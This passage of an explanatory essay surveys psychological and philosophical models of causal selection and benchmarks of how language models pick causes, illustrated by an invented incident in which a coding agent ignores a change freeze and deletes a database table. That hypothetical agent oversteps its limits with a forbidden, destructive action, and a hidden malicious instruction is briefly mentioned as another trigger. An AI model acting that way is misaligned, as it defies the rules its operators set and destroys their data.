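Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, accept this division and treat selection as the step after people have learned the facts and separated the causes from the non-causes. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* presents a related model for uncertain cases. In that model, people call something a cause more readily the surer they are that the outcome would have been different without it.

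### Staying close to what happened

The calculations so far assume that the actual incident has no influence on which cases people imagine. Nine in ten imagined cases therefore contain no freeze violation, even though people know that one occurred. Quillien and Lucas find this implausible, because someone thinking about how a particular day could have gone differently will keep much of that day the same.

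Quillien and Lucas borrow a rule from earlier research on statements of the form "if X had happened, Y would have happened". Under this rule, when people imagine a case, they keep each factor as it actually was with probability s, and otherwise draw its value at random from its usual probabilities. A factor that did occur, and that usually occurs with probability P, appears in imagined cases with probability s + (1 − s)P. Their best estimate of s is 0.73, so the freeze violation appears in about 76% of imagined cases and the delete right in about 97%.

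With these values the models give the following scores:

| Factor | Needed together? | Necessity-sufficiency | Correlation, usual probabilities | Correlation, near the actual case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze violation (A) | Yes | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Delete right (B) | Yes | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Agent's forbidden deletion (A) | No, either is enough | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Routine clean-up job (B) | No, either is enough | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

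The delete right gains the most in the conjunctive case, because when people keep the violation in most of the cases they imagine, the right more often decides whether the table survives. The same factor still scores highest in all three columns, so an incident this simple can't show which model is correct.

In Quillien and Lucas's second study, a player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins with at least two coloured balls. The chance of drawing a coloured ball is 5% from the first urn, 50% from the second and 95% from the third. When all three balls were coloured, people rated the draw from the 50% urn highest as a cause of the win (6.52 on a nine-point scale), followed by the 5% urn (5.52) and the 95% urn (5.12). *Plural Causes* later found the same preference for the 50% urn. But when the 95% urn produced a black ball and the other two balls were coloured, people rated the draw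 from the 5% urn higher (7.65) than the draw from the 50% urn (6.36).

The rules and the odds were the same in both versions, so a model that samples only from the usual probabilities must give the same scores for both and can't produce the reversal. If people imagine cases close to what happened, then in the second version they mostly imagine that the draw from the 95% urn fails and the player needs both of the other draws. The outcome then varies most with the less likely of those two.

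### How well the models fit

Quillien first compared how well the models fit the average ratings from the casino game, including versions that adjusted each factor's score for its rival's score. In the conjunctive game, the adjusted correlation model fit better than every other model, including Halpern and Hitchcock's account and the necessity-sufficiency measure. In the disjunctive game, the adjusted correlation model, the necessity-sufficiency measure and an adjusted version of the simple subtraction measure fit about equally well, and Halpern and Hitchcock's account fit worse.

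Quillien and Lucas then tested their model against nine existing studies, on subjects ranging from blame within a losing team to which states won Joe Biden the 2020 election. Their model did well on all of them, but so did the necessity-sufficiency measure, and a correlation model that didn't include what had actually happened often did well too. Most earlier experiments had used two causes and one outcome, and the models' predictions for such cases are too similar to tell the models apart. Quillien and Lucas therefore designed four new studies to distinguish between them.

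The first experiment was small, with 37 people in the analysis, but it tested a case where the models make opposite predictions. A player needed coloured balls from three of four urns and drew them from all four. Two of the urns gave a coloured ball one time in ten and the other two nine times in ten. The player had one ball to spare, so no single draw was necessary and all four fail the necessity test. The rest of that measure gives likely events higher scores. The correlation model gives the rare draws higher scores, and participants also rated them higher, at 6.45 on average against 5.35 for the common ones.

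For the other studies, Quillien and Lucas report how closely each model's scores correlated with people's average ratings:

| Study | Averages compared | Correlation near the actual case | Necessity-sufficiency | Correlation, usual probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three urns, two coloured balls needed | 5 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Three urns, one ball of each colour needed | 5 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
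| Pinball videos | 8 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

The necessity-sufficiency measure fitted the average answers best in the two-colour study, which had 545 participants, but its lead nearly disappeared when the models were fitted to individual answers. The study's main aim was to test whether people stay close to the actual case, and the model without that assumption performed badly throughout.

In the pinball videos, a flipper at the top sends a ball right, and a second flipper sends it into a winning bucket. A third flipper, on the left, never touches the ball. People agreed much more strongly that the top flipper had caused the win when the unused flipper pointed away from its bucket (7.11) than when it pointed towards one, so that the player would have won either way (4.95). Even the unused flipper's usual tendency slightly affected the ratings. This is hard to explain unless people think about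 what might have happened.

These fits deserve some caution because they rest on only five or eight averages, and Quillien and Lucas chose the value of s that best fit the same studies. They did the same for the necessity-sufficiency measure, whose best value was 0.15. Icard and colleagues also did not settle on one definition of sufficiency. Quillien and Lucas tried another definition that Icard and colleagues had suggested and found no improvement, but a different one might fit better.

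Their own model also fits disjunctive cases poorly. With s at 0.73, raising the probability of the agent's forbidden deletion from 0.1 to 0.9 raises its score only from 0.14 to 0.16, while raising the clean-up job's probability by the same amount lowers the forbidden deletion's score from 0.44 to 0.14. The model therefore predicts that the other factor's probability matters far more than the factor's own, but the opposite happened in the casino game. The necessity-sufficiency measure, which doesn't depend on the other factor in these cases, is closer to people's judgments.

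The models make the same predictions for simple conjunctive incidents but differ on more complex ones. If three safeguards failed and any two of those failures would have caused the outage, the correlation model would often predict that people pick a safeguard of middling reliability, while the necessity-sufficiency measure would tend to predict that they pick the most common failure.

### A rule has no probability

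The calculations above used the frequency of freeze violations and ignored that they are forbidden. If agents ignored nine freezes in ten, violations would be as common as delete rights, both with a probability of 0.9, and the necessity-sufficiency measure would give each factor 0.91. People probably wouldn't see the two as equal causes, judging by Roxborough and Cumby's variant of the pen story. In it, professors always took pens although they were not allowed to, and assistants never did although they were allowed to. People still tended to blame the shortage on the professor.

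Icard and colleagues deal with this by broadening P(A) to mean how readily people imagine A, which depends on both how common and how proper A is. People asked to suggest an alternative to a story often mention what somebody should have done, which is some evidence for this view. But Icard and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rule for combining the two influences. Lowering P(A) from 0.9 to 0.5 because the freeze forbids the script would give the violation 0.95 and the delete right 0.55. Lowering it to 0.1 would bring back 0.99 and 0.19. The violation is the main cause either way, but a modeller who chooses the number afterwards can obtain almost any gap between the factors.

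A single number for abnormality may not be enough to predict which cause people pick. In Icard and colleagues' own experiments, when the outcome needed both factors, breaking a rule raised a factor's average rating from 3.37 to 5.61 on a seven-point scale, while being unlikely raised it from 4.58 to 5.58. When either factor was enough, breaking a rule lowered the rating by 0.9 points and being unlikely lowered it by 0.8. If breaking a rule were simply more abnormal than being unlikely, it should have produced the larger fall as well as the larger rise. However, the two experiments used different stories, so the mismatch could have other explanations.

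Halpern and Hitchcock rank worlds by normality without numbers, and they allow two worlds to be incomparable when different kinds of norm conflict. In the pen story they let the rule decide, even though professors there usually do take pens. Sometimes an outside scale is available, as when Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law ranks their states of mind, and Halpern and Hitchcock use that ranking to explain why Anne is the main cause if Bob was careless, but Bob is the main cause if he acted maliciously. Few companies have such a scale for weighing a breached freeze against an overly broad permission.

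It must also be possible to tell whether a norm was broken without already knowing what caused the problem. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a rule such as "don't cause problems" can't help anyone find the cause, because you have to know who caused the problem to tell who broke the rule. A policy that agents must not cause data loss would be useless here for the same reason. A change freeze works because anyone can check whether the agent ran the script.

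Quillien and Lucas leave moral norms out of their sampling rule and suggest that future research combine norms, probabilities and closeness. One way to test the models more strictly would be to estimate the number for a broken rule from people's ratings of a conjunctive incident, then use the same number to predict their ratings of a disjunctive one. If 0.5 is right for the ignored freeze, the necessity-sufficiency measure should give the forbidden deletion 0.5 and the routine clean-up job 0.9.

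## Why people pick the abnormal cause, and when it misleads

In the formal models, people name the rule-breaker because the broken rule affects which alternatives they imagine. That assumption goes back to *Cause and Norm*, and several psychologists and philosophers reject it. Reuter and colleagues point out that the professor who took the pen violated a norm and that his violation also had a bad effect. People who name him may be responding to the violation itself, or they may want somebody to blame for the missing pens. They may also think the experimenter is asking who was responsible. Whether they are making a mistake depends partly on which of these explanations is right.

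### Three explanations

Hitchcock and Knobe start from what people think about when something goes wrong. In their example, a reviewer rejects a journal paper for using the word "and" more than three times on a page. The researchers who wrote it immediately imagine what a more ordinary reviewer would have decided, not what would have happened if the reviewer had written a pop song about the paper.

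Hitchcock and Knobe cite an experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which participants were told about a Mr Jones who died in a traffic accident on his way home. Those told that he had left work early tended to think "if only he had left at his regular time", and those told that he had taken a scenic route wished he had taken his usual one. People then call an event a cause if the outcome changes in the alternative that comes to mind, as in the formal models.

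Mark Alicke's culpable control model attributes the effect to the desire to blame. Danks, Rose and Machery, in *Demoralizing causation*, describe the model as a two-stage process. People first make a causal judgment that norms don't influence, and the desire to blame or praise someone then alters it. If this model is right, the abnormal-cause effect is a bias. An engineer who is angry with the coding agent, for example, would overstate how much the freeze violation contributed to the loss.

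The third explanation concerns the meaning of "cause". In *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions in Contexts of Norm Violations*, Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann argue that the word can refer either to the mechanism that produced an outcome or to a person's accountability for it. Participants may have accountability in mind, in which case they answer a different question from the one the experimenter meant to ask. Sytsma (2020), in *Causation, Responsibility, and Typicality*, goes further and argues that the ordinary concept of causation is itself partly normative, much like the concept of responsibility. If so, participants answer the experimenter's question correctly, and researchers have misunderstood what "cause" means.

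All three explanations predict that people will name the freeze violation in the database incident. Samland and Waldmann, in *How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences*, point out one place where they differ. Blame should inflate people's estimates of how strongly the rule-breaker influenced the outcome. If norms only guide the choice among alternatives, people's picture of how the causes work should stay the same. The main predictions are roughly these:

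| What a broken norm affects | Effect for a faulty machine part? | Effect if the person didn't know the rule? | Effect on estimates of how strongly a cause works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which alternatives come to mind | Yes | Yes | No |
| The wish to blame someone | No | Weaker | Yes |
| The answer to a question about responsibility | Only if people hold parts responsible | Weaker | No |

### Faults without a culprit

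Hitchcock and Knobe looked for cases in which something breaks a norm but nobody deserves blame. They gave a questionnaire to 3,422 people, of whom 327 said they were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy.

In one story, a hospital patient can receive a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign the request. The pharmacist confirms that the drug is in stock. The doctor signs even though hospital policy forbids the drug for this use, and the patient recovers. People rated their agreement that each person's decision caused the recovery on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 3.9 for the doctor and 2.5 for the pharmacist. Nobody can be to blame for a recovery, so Hitchcock and Knobe conclude that blame can't explain the difference. But Alicke's model covers praise as well as blame, and some participants may have wanted to give the doctor credit for a decision that turned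 out well. The doctor's average was also just below the midpoint of the scale, so participants as a group slightly disagreed that the doctor caused the recovery and disagreed more strongly that the pharmacist did.

The second story has no people in it. A machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery and the red one is not, but one day both do. Participants rated the red wire 4.9 as the cause and the black wire 2.7, a larger difference than in the hospital story. The philosophers showed the same pattern in both stories, which makes it less likely that participants were confusing causation with something else.

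People who single out a wire may still be thinking about responsibility, so the machine story can't rule out the responsibility explanation. In *Crossed Wires*, Sytsma ran six studies of the story with 1,492 participants and found that they tended to assign responsibility and even blame to the faulty part. He argues that they used these words in a broadly normative sense that wasn't distinctively moral. But if "responsible" can mean little more than "the part that wasn't doing what it should", the responsibility explanation becomes hard to distinguish from Hitchcock and Knobe's.

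Games of chance give the alternatives explanation better support. A green ball in the casino game breaks no rule and has no function, yet people rated it as more of a cause when it was rarer. Blame and responsibility don't obviously explain that. Broken rules may still work differently from rare events. Sytsma and his colleagues predicted that statistical norms would affect causal judgments quite differently from rules, and he reports that their data bear this out.

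### Agents who did not know the rule

*The role of prescriptive norms and knowledge in children's and adults' causal selection* (2016) examined how blame and beliefs about an agent's state of mind affect causal selection. In its story of the bear and the hedgehog, adults but not children stopped naming the hedgehog as the cause when it didn't know the rule. The hedgehog breaks the rule either way, so the alternative in which it leaves the pens alone should come to mind just as easily. But ignorance excuses people from blame and reduces their accountability, so the adults' answers favour the blame and responsibility explanations.

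A defender of Hitchcock and Knobe could reply that breaking a rule unknowingly is less abnormal than breaking it on purpose. That is plausible, but it needs separate evidence. Otherwise, one could adjust the meaning of "abnormal" to fit any result. The children's answers fit the alternatives explanation.

In *Causal attributions and the trolley problem*, Sytsma and Livengood (2022) studied a case in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people judge that the person at the switch ought to divert it, but they also hold her more responsible for what happens if she does. Participants were more likely to say that she had caused the outcome when she flipped the switch than when she stood by, in line with their judgments of responsibility. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people look for departures from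 what ought to happen. One weakness of the comparison is that flipping the switch is an action and standing by is an omission, and people may find it easier to see actions as causes.

### Changing how people learn and what they are asked

If blame distorts people's view of how causes work, it should do so even when they see the evidence directly. Danks and colleagues tested this with a story about a man named Jones, who hates his neighbour. The neighbour is growing the last specimens of an orchid that could yield a cancer treatment. Jones steals a bottle labelled "poison" and injects the contents into a hose that waters some of the orchids. The bottle may really contain poison, fertiliser or plain water. In a neutral story, the question was whether a plant on a Pacific island gives people a rash.

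Each of 63 students saw both stories, followed by 48 individual cases. A case showed, for example, whether an orchid had received the liquid and whether it had died or flowered. In some sequences the effect occurred in 75% of cases with the suspected cause and 25% of cases without it. In others the rates were reversed or equal. The students then rated the causal relationship from −100 to +100. Their ratings followed these rates and did not differ reliably between the stories. The ratings of 48 people in a second experiment did not differ reliably between the stories either. How much participants blamed Jones did not predict their ratings.

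In a third experiment, people read one of the stories and were told only how many of the plants had died or how many of the villagers had rashes (most, half or few). This time, those who read the story about Jones gave higher causal ratings. Danks and colleagues conclude that norms influence judgments about cases people read about, but probably not what they learn from a series of observations. Samland and Waldmann likewise found that norms stopped influencing causal judgments when participants learned the causal information trial by trial.

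These results are hard to reconcile with Alicke's model, but they don't show which of the other two explanations is right. Participants in the Jones experiments estimated the strength of a single suspected cause, so they weren't choosing between causes. A "poison" label is also some evidence that a bottle's contents are harmful. Participants who had only the story may have relied on the label, while those who had seen 48 cases didn't need to. Some kinds of norm also still affect people who learn from experience. In the video experiments by Henne, O'Neill and colleagues, watching a few earlier collisions was enough to influence which event people selected.

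Rewording the question can remove the influence of normality. Woodward describes a question used by the psychologist Patricia Cheng, which asks how probable an effect would be if a cause were introduced where no others were present. By design, the answer doesn't depend on how common that cause is. For the database, the question would have to be how likely a freeze violation is to destroy a table in an account with the delete right. The answer is the same whether agents violate one freeze in ten or nine in ten.

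However, people's answers to the ordinary question are not just a misunderstanding. Many participants who were given the story of the unoiled machine misremembered "allowed" as "caused", although nobody had asked them about causes. Sytsma can accept this result, because he thinks responsibility is part of what "caused" means. It is harder to accept for anyone who blames the wording of the test question. *The Responsibility Account* (Sytsma, 2021) reports two preregistered studies in which participants ranked statements that combined a causal claim with a normative one. Sytsma takes the results to support his view.

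No single explanation fits all of these findings well. The alternatives people imagine best explain the effects of rarity in games and videos, while the hedgehog and trolley cases suggest that responsibility matters once people are involved. Either explanation could apply to an incident caused by an AI agent, because readers may see the agent as a faulty part or as a culprit.

### A use for selection

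Even if people select causes because of how their imagination works, the habit could still be useful. Hitchcock and Knobe ask why anyone needs to select causes, since somebody who knows how every factor affects the outcome can already predict what would happen if any of them changed. They answer that selection directs attention to the factors worth changing. A student who failed a test would have avoided the F if a lion had eaten the teacher, but it is more useful for her to think about how much she drank the night before.

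They argue that abnormal factors usually make good targets for intervention, for a different reason with each kind of norm:

- With statistical norms, the repair is more likely to work again. Sending papers to ordinary reviewers is a sound general policy. Writing papers with almost no "and" in them helps only if the strange reviewer turns up.
- With moral norms, the repair makes something bad better. The pens would also have lasted if the assistant had gone without, but that would have inconvenienced the person who was following the rule.
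- With norms of proper functioning, the repair restores the design. If Lauren forgets to oil a machine, the factory could have Jane do it, but then Jane might neglect her own work, and the two would have to coordinate.

In an earlier experiment by Knobe, people rated Lauren's causal role in the breakdown at 3.34 on a scale from 0 to 6, and Jane's at 0.37.

The argument also applies to good outcomes. A hospital that wanted more patients to receive the forbidden drug would achieve little by encouraging pharmacists, who sign such requests anyway, so it would have to persuade the doctors. Hitchcock and Knobe claim that people's criteria for selecting causes generally lead to good interventions, but accept that the selected cause will not always be the best one to change.

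The argument has a gap when applied to incidents. Woodward points out that someone who wants to *produce* a fire where dry leaves are common should bring a match, but someone who wants to *prevent* one can remove either the match or the leaves. If only their frequencies matter, the choice makes no difference. The same holds for the invented database incident, in which a loss occurs in 9% of freezes. Making every agent break the freeze would raise that to 90%, while giving every account the delete right would raise it only to 10%. Eliminating either factor would reduce it to zero.

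Some researchers reply that the rare factor is still the sensible one to select, because targeting it is better for producing the outcome and no worse for preventing it. But companies write incident reports to prevent losses, and for that purpose the frequencies of the two factors give no reason to prefer the violation. Reasons to prefer it would have to come from other considerations, such as the cost of each repair or the other losses each repair would prevent.

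### Judgments that norms leave alone

If norms affected every causal judgment, the usefulness of selection would matter less, because nobody could establish what contributed to an incident without first deciding who had broken a rule. But Woodward argues that some correct causal judgments don't involve selecting the abnormal cause. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock breaks it, her throw is the cause, however often either of them throws rocks. Likewise, whether a poison killed a particular person doesn't depend on how often people swallow it. Woodward cites forthcoming experiments by Cheng and colleagues with simulated collisions, in which people gave the real cause the highest possible rating and the pre-empted one zero, regardless of how common each was.

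Woodward concludes that people ask several kinds of causal question and that only some of them involve causal selection. An investigator can therefore ask whether the clean-up job scheduled for midnight destroyed the table, and answer no, without considering what was normal at the company.

Some philosophers go further and conclude from the experiments that norms help determine whether something is a cause at all. Halpern and Hitchcock's theory, for example, implies that the delete right did not cause the loss. McDonald, in *Norms in Actual Causation*, objects that this makes causation depend on human conventions, and that conventions conflict. If a permission is normal by a team's habits but abnormal by a security auditor's standards, it would be a cause of the loss for the auditor but not for the team.

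McDonald proposes instead that causation always holds relative to a range of possibilities. The violation made a difference if the possibilities include the agent obeying the freeze, and the delete right made a difference if they include the same violation from an account without that right. Both are facts about the database, and norms only influence which one people focus on.

Hitchcock and Knobe could answer that a concept of causation without norms would have no use, so people would never have acquired one. McDonald replies that people may acquire such a concept simply because of how they learn. When one shape on a screen touches another and the second immediately moves, viewers see the first as launching the second. A large enough gap or delay destroys this impression. Seeing a launch requires only a single event, whereas judging what is normal requires comparing it with other events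 of the same type. Even newborns seem to respond to such cues, so the earliest concept of causation may contain no norms. This proposal about child development is not established, and McDonald allows that norms might influence which cues children notice. But the experiments on selection are compatible with it, because they show what people call a cause, and the table's dependence on the delete right is the same whatever people call it.

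### One loss or twelve

Woodward also describes a case in which naming the abnormal factor may lead people to fix the wrong problem. Malnutrition weakens the immune system, and any of many infections can then be fatal. Each particular infection is rarer than malnutrition, so a doctor filling in a death certificate will probably name the infection. A public health worker might name malnutrition, because preventing it would protect people against all the infections. Woodward knows of no experiments on such cases, but he sees good reasons to choose malnutrition, even if most people would not.

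The delete right in the invented incident could be a hazard of the same kind. Suppose that twelve events a year could misuse it, and that each would destroy a table. One is a freeze violation. The others include a mistyped table name, a script meant for the test database, and a malicious instruction hidden in a file that the agent reads. Assuming that both repairs work perfectly, the numbers are:

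| Repair | Losses prevented each year | Losses remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce the freeze | 1 | 11 |
| Narrow the delete right | 12 | 0 |
| Do both | 12 | 0 |

If a lost table costs $10,000, enforcing the freeze saves $10,000 a year and narrowing the right saves $120,000. Narrowing the right is the better choice unless it costs at least $110,000 a year more than enforcing the freeze, for example because engineers have to approve routine deletions by hand. Even if it stopped only three-quarters of the losses, it would prevent nine of the twelve. If it stops all twelve, also enforcing the freeze protects no more tables, although the freeze may have other uses.

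A report that names the freeze violation is still correct about that loss, but such reports mislead a manager who adds up a year of them. Each of the twelve reports names whatever was unusual that day, such as the typo, the wrong database or the ignored freeze, so the manager counts twelve different root causes, each occurring once. The count leaves out the delete right, which contributed to every loss. Naming only the unusual cause also reinforces itself, because as more companies grant such rights, the rights look more normal and people become less likely to name them.

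Hitchcock and Knobe's example of the strange reviewer shows when naming the abnormal factor helps prevent a recurrence. Avoiding the word "and" is a poor repair because it helps only when that one abnormality occurs. If nearly all misuse of the delete right happened during freezes, enforcing the freeze would prevent almost everything that narrowing the right would, and the violation would be the natural thing to fix. Somebody must also be able to prevent the violation. Repeating an instruction that the agent has already ignored may achieve nothing, but a lock that blocks its commands during a freeze could work. The case for fixing the abnormal factor is stronger when the ordinary factor has a purpose, as the delete right does if the agent has to delete old tables every night.

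It also matters whether the broken rule is related to the harm. The rule Zoe broke by logging in was about answering the phone, so enforcing it would have prevented the email only by coincidence. Two permitted logins in the afternoon would send another email.

Naming the abnormal factor hides a hazard when many different events can trigger the loss, nobody can prevent them all, and they share an ordinary condition that the company could change at reasonable cost. The hazard is easiest to miss when that condition became normal through habit and nobody ever judged it to be safe. Each uneventful month since launch has made the delete right seem more normal.

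Hitchcock and Knobe distinguish their view, which has nothing to do with economic cost, from a standard that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970. Under his standard, the cause of a harm is whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Applied to all twelve losses, it would probably pick out whoever controls the agent's permissions. But nobody can apply it to a single report that mentions only the freeze. An investigator needs to know which factors the twelve incidents had in common, which is possible only if each report recorded the permissions that everybody took for granted.

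## Whether language models pick the abnormal cause in test stories

If a language model writes the twelve reports about lost tables, the manager's chance of noticing the delete permission depends partly on how that model selects causes. Models learn from text written by people, who usually mention the spark and leave out the oxygen, so a model might well have acquired the same habit. But its training text also includes engineering manuals and philosophy papers that discuss the conditions most people ignore. Researchers can test which causes models select by giving them the stories that psychologists gave people. Both causal factors are in each story, so if a model names only one, the omission didn't come from the story.

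### Borrowing the psychologists' stories

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses 144 stories from 20 papers on causal judgment. In one, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who isn't allowed to get on, climbs up anyway, and the horse breaks under their weight. Participants were asked whether Billy caused the horse to break. For each story, 25 people answered yes or no. More than 60% said yes in 48 stories, fewer than 40% did in 50, and between 40% and 60% did in the other 46.

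The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, matched the human verdict (yes, no or split) on 43% of the stories, and RoBERTa, a much smaller model, matched it on 34%, about the same as guessing. Neither figure shows whether a model shares the abnormal-cause effect, because a mismatch could have many sources.

Nie and colleagues therefore estimated how much each feature of a story changed the answers. Two experts had labelled the stories by causal structure, by whether the event was normal, by the kind of norm involved and by three other features. The measure, which comes from survey research, is the average marginal component effect. For normality, the calculation is:

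1. Take all the stories labelled "abnormal" and average the answers, counting yes as 1 and no as 0.
2. Do the same for all the stories labelled "normal".
3. Subtract the normal average from the abnormal one.

For example, if people said yes 60% of the time in the abnormal stories and 35% in the normal ones, the effect would be 0.25, or 25 percentage points. For a model, the calculation uses the probability that it answers yes instead of a one for yes or a zero for no. An effect of zero means normality made no difference on average.

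An abnormal event raised the share of yes answers by about 25 points among people. The effect was stronger in text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, than in people or in any other model. Three smaller models showed no preference for abnormal events, probably because they could not follow the stories. Nie and colleagues asked several models each to explain ten of their mismatched causal answers. One of the three smaller models, text-curie-001, got the facts of the story wrong in eight of its ten explanations, while GPT-4 made no such errors.

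The models also differed on which kind of norm mattered. People answered yes more often in stories about prescriptive norms than in stories about statistical norms, and so did GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1. Text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT showed a strong opposite pattern. If this carried over to the database incident, the rarity of freeze violations would influence those two models' answers more than the company's rule against them. However, this comparison averages over all stories of each kind, including those in which the event was normal, so it is only a rough guide to how a model responds when somebody breaks a rule.

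### What an average over stories can hide

The 25-point figure has a similar weakness, because it compares different groups of stories rather than two versions of one story, as psychologists usually do, and the groups may differ in more than normality. Surveys that use this measure normally avoid the problem by assigning the features at random, but Nie and colleagues had to use the stories as the original experimenters had written them.

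The average also combines conjunctive and disjunctive stories, although people's preference reverses between the two. If three-quarters of the stories were conjunctive, and abnormality raised the yes answers by 40 points in those and lowered them by 20 points in the rest, the overall effect would be 25 points (0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 20). A model that favoured rule-breakers by 25 points in every story would get the same result, so a model could match people on this measure even if its answers didn't depend on how the causes combined.

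Nie and colleagues also found that prompting the same model in different ways noticeably changed its sensitivity to abnormal events. All of the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results show that some language models have exhibited the effect, but they are weak evidence about the models that write incident reports now.

### Agreeing with the majority

BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tests for language models, includes a 187-question "causal judgment" task. It probably overlaps with *MoCa*, because Nie and colleagues had submitted an earlier version of their stories to BIG-Bench, the larger collection from which the task comes. The model has to determine how a typical person would answer, according to the task description reproduced in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). A model could do well on the task by knowing what people tend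 to say, even if it would list every cause in its own report.

Some of the questions aren't about causes. In the first example, a man tries to shoot his neighbour, but his hand slips, and the bullet bounces off a boulder and hits the neighbour anyway. The question is whether he shot the neighbour intentionally.

Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, counted 46 such questions about intention. They removed these, duplicates, and stories that lacked essential information, then added 30 questions by asking about different events in existing stories. This gave them 163 stories. They had GPT-4o rewrite 155 of these six times each, changing the setting but keeping the logic and the expected answer. The resulting test, HCR-Bench, has 1,093 stories.

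Without guidance from theory, models scored between 55% and 67% on the test. Always answering yes would score 53.8%, and four people averaged 65.75% on a sample of 100 stories. The models included GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have long since replaced all four.

Zhang and colleagues then made norms and intentions an explicit part of the procedure. The model first lists the events in the story. For each event, it decides whether it contributed to the outcome, whether it was necessary or sufficient, whether it broke a norm and whether somebody did it knowingly. A fixed rule then turns these findings into a yes or a no. The table gives the percentage of expected answers at each stage for five of the models.

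| Model | Answer alone | After listing events | After working out the factors | After applying the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8 | 62.3 | 64.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.7 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7 | 58.8 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 58.9 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 67.5 |

For four of the five models, nearly all of the gain came from the rule. GPT-4o described the violations and intentions well enough for the rule to use them, but when it chose the cause itself from the same findings, it did no better than before. This suggests that noticing a broken norm and using it to choose a cause are separate abilities.

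The size of the gain is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues had used the same rule to check the expected answers for the 930 rewritten stories, and all of them passed, so the rule's success on those stories partly reflects how the answers were checked. The causal questions in BIG-Bench Hard provide better evidence because their answers come from experiments with people. GPT-4's score on those questions rose from 62.5% to 74.6%, but this test isn't independent either, since HCR-Bench was developed from the same stories.

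The rule also seems to get disjunctive cases wrong. When either of two simultaneous events would have been enough to cause the outcome, the rule selects the one with more responsibility, judged by norm violation and intention. If a violation adds responsibility, the rule would pick the agent's forbidden deletion over the routine clean-up job, but people tend to favour the permitted cause in such cases.

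### Why a high score isn't a correct answer

Both tests score models on agreement with people, which is different from being right about causes. Most people would probably deny that the delete right caused the loss of the table, so a model that said it did would lose a mark, even though the delete right was a real causal factor. That answer may be more useful to an investigator than the one most people would give.

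Reducing people's opinions to a single expected answer also means that a story on which people split 51 to 49 counts the same as one on which they all agree. Zhang and colleagues explain that this is why the average person scores only 69.6% on the BIG-Bench Hard task, while the best person reached 100%. A model that scores 70% may share most people's tendencies and disagree on stories where opinion is closely split, or it may have different tendencies that happen to produce many of the same answers.

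In the version of the unoiled-machine story that Zhang and colleagues use as an example, oiling the machine isn't Kate's responsibility, but she notices that Janet has forgotten to do it. The expected answer is that Kate's omission caused the breakdown. In the experiment by Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, however, most people denied this when Kate had no duty to act. The difference may be due to what Kate knew, and a model that based its answer only on her duties would get the question wrong.

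Recent scores on the BIG-Bench Hard task come from small models. In a preprint dated December 2026, *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally*, Sarhan, Hegelich and colleagues report 61.5% for GPT-4.1 nano, 52.4% for Llama 3.2 3B and 49.2% for Qwen2.5 3B when the models answered directly. Their figures imply that a typical person would say yes to 97 of the 187 questions and no to the other 90, so a model could score about 50% by giving the same answer every time. The two 3B models almost always answered no. Of the 97 questions where yes was expected, Qwen said yes to nine and Llama to eleven, which is too few to show whether either model prefers some causes over others.

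A more elaborate procedure, in which the models repeatedly summarised and criticised their reading of the story, raised the three scores to 64.7%, 54.5% and 56.1%. The summaries tended to retain the agent's intention, which again suggests that models answer more like people when they are made to consider it.

Sarhan and colleagues chose small models partly because the strongest ones already score near the maximum on many benchmarks. Scores on this task for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. Even a very high score would be difficult to interpret, because the stories and their results were published years ago and a model may have memorized them.

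### Following the rules of probability

Models can resemble people in one kind of causal judgment and differ in another. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 models eleven tasks that 48 students had already done. Each task describes two independent causes that can produce the same effect and lists which of these have been observed. The respondent then rates how likely another of them is, from 0 to 100.

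The two contractors who failed to deliver building supplies illustrate this. Suppose each fails one time in five, either failure delays the building, and nothing else can delay it. If the building is late and the first contractor delivered on time, the second must have failed. But if the first contractor failed, that already explains the delay, so the chance that the second also failed is only the usual 20%. Psychologists call this "explaining away".

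The original tasks give no such numbers, so they have no single correct answer, but the probability should still fall. In the students' answers it fell by only about 10 points. The students also tended to treat one cause as evidence for the other, although the task said the causes were independent. Most models showed much stronger explaining away and treated the two causes as independent.

To describe these differences, Dettki and colleagues fitted an equation to each set of answers:

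P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁(1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The strengths m₁ and m₂ are the chances that each cause produces the effect, and b is the chance that something unmentioned does. With b at 0.1 and both strengths at 0.8, one cause makes the effect 82% likely (1 − 0.9 × 0.2), and both make it about 96% likely. Most models' answers fitted higher strengths and a lower b than the students' did, which means the students allowed more for unmentioned causes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers fitted strengths near 1 and a b near 0, as if the stated causes were certain to work and were the only ones possible. The instructions didn't say whether to consider unmentioned causes, so neither the models nor the students were necessarily wrong.

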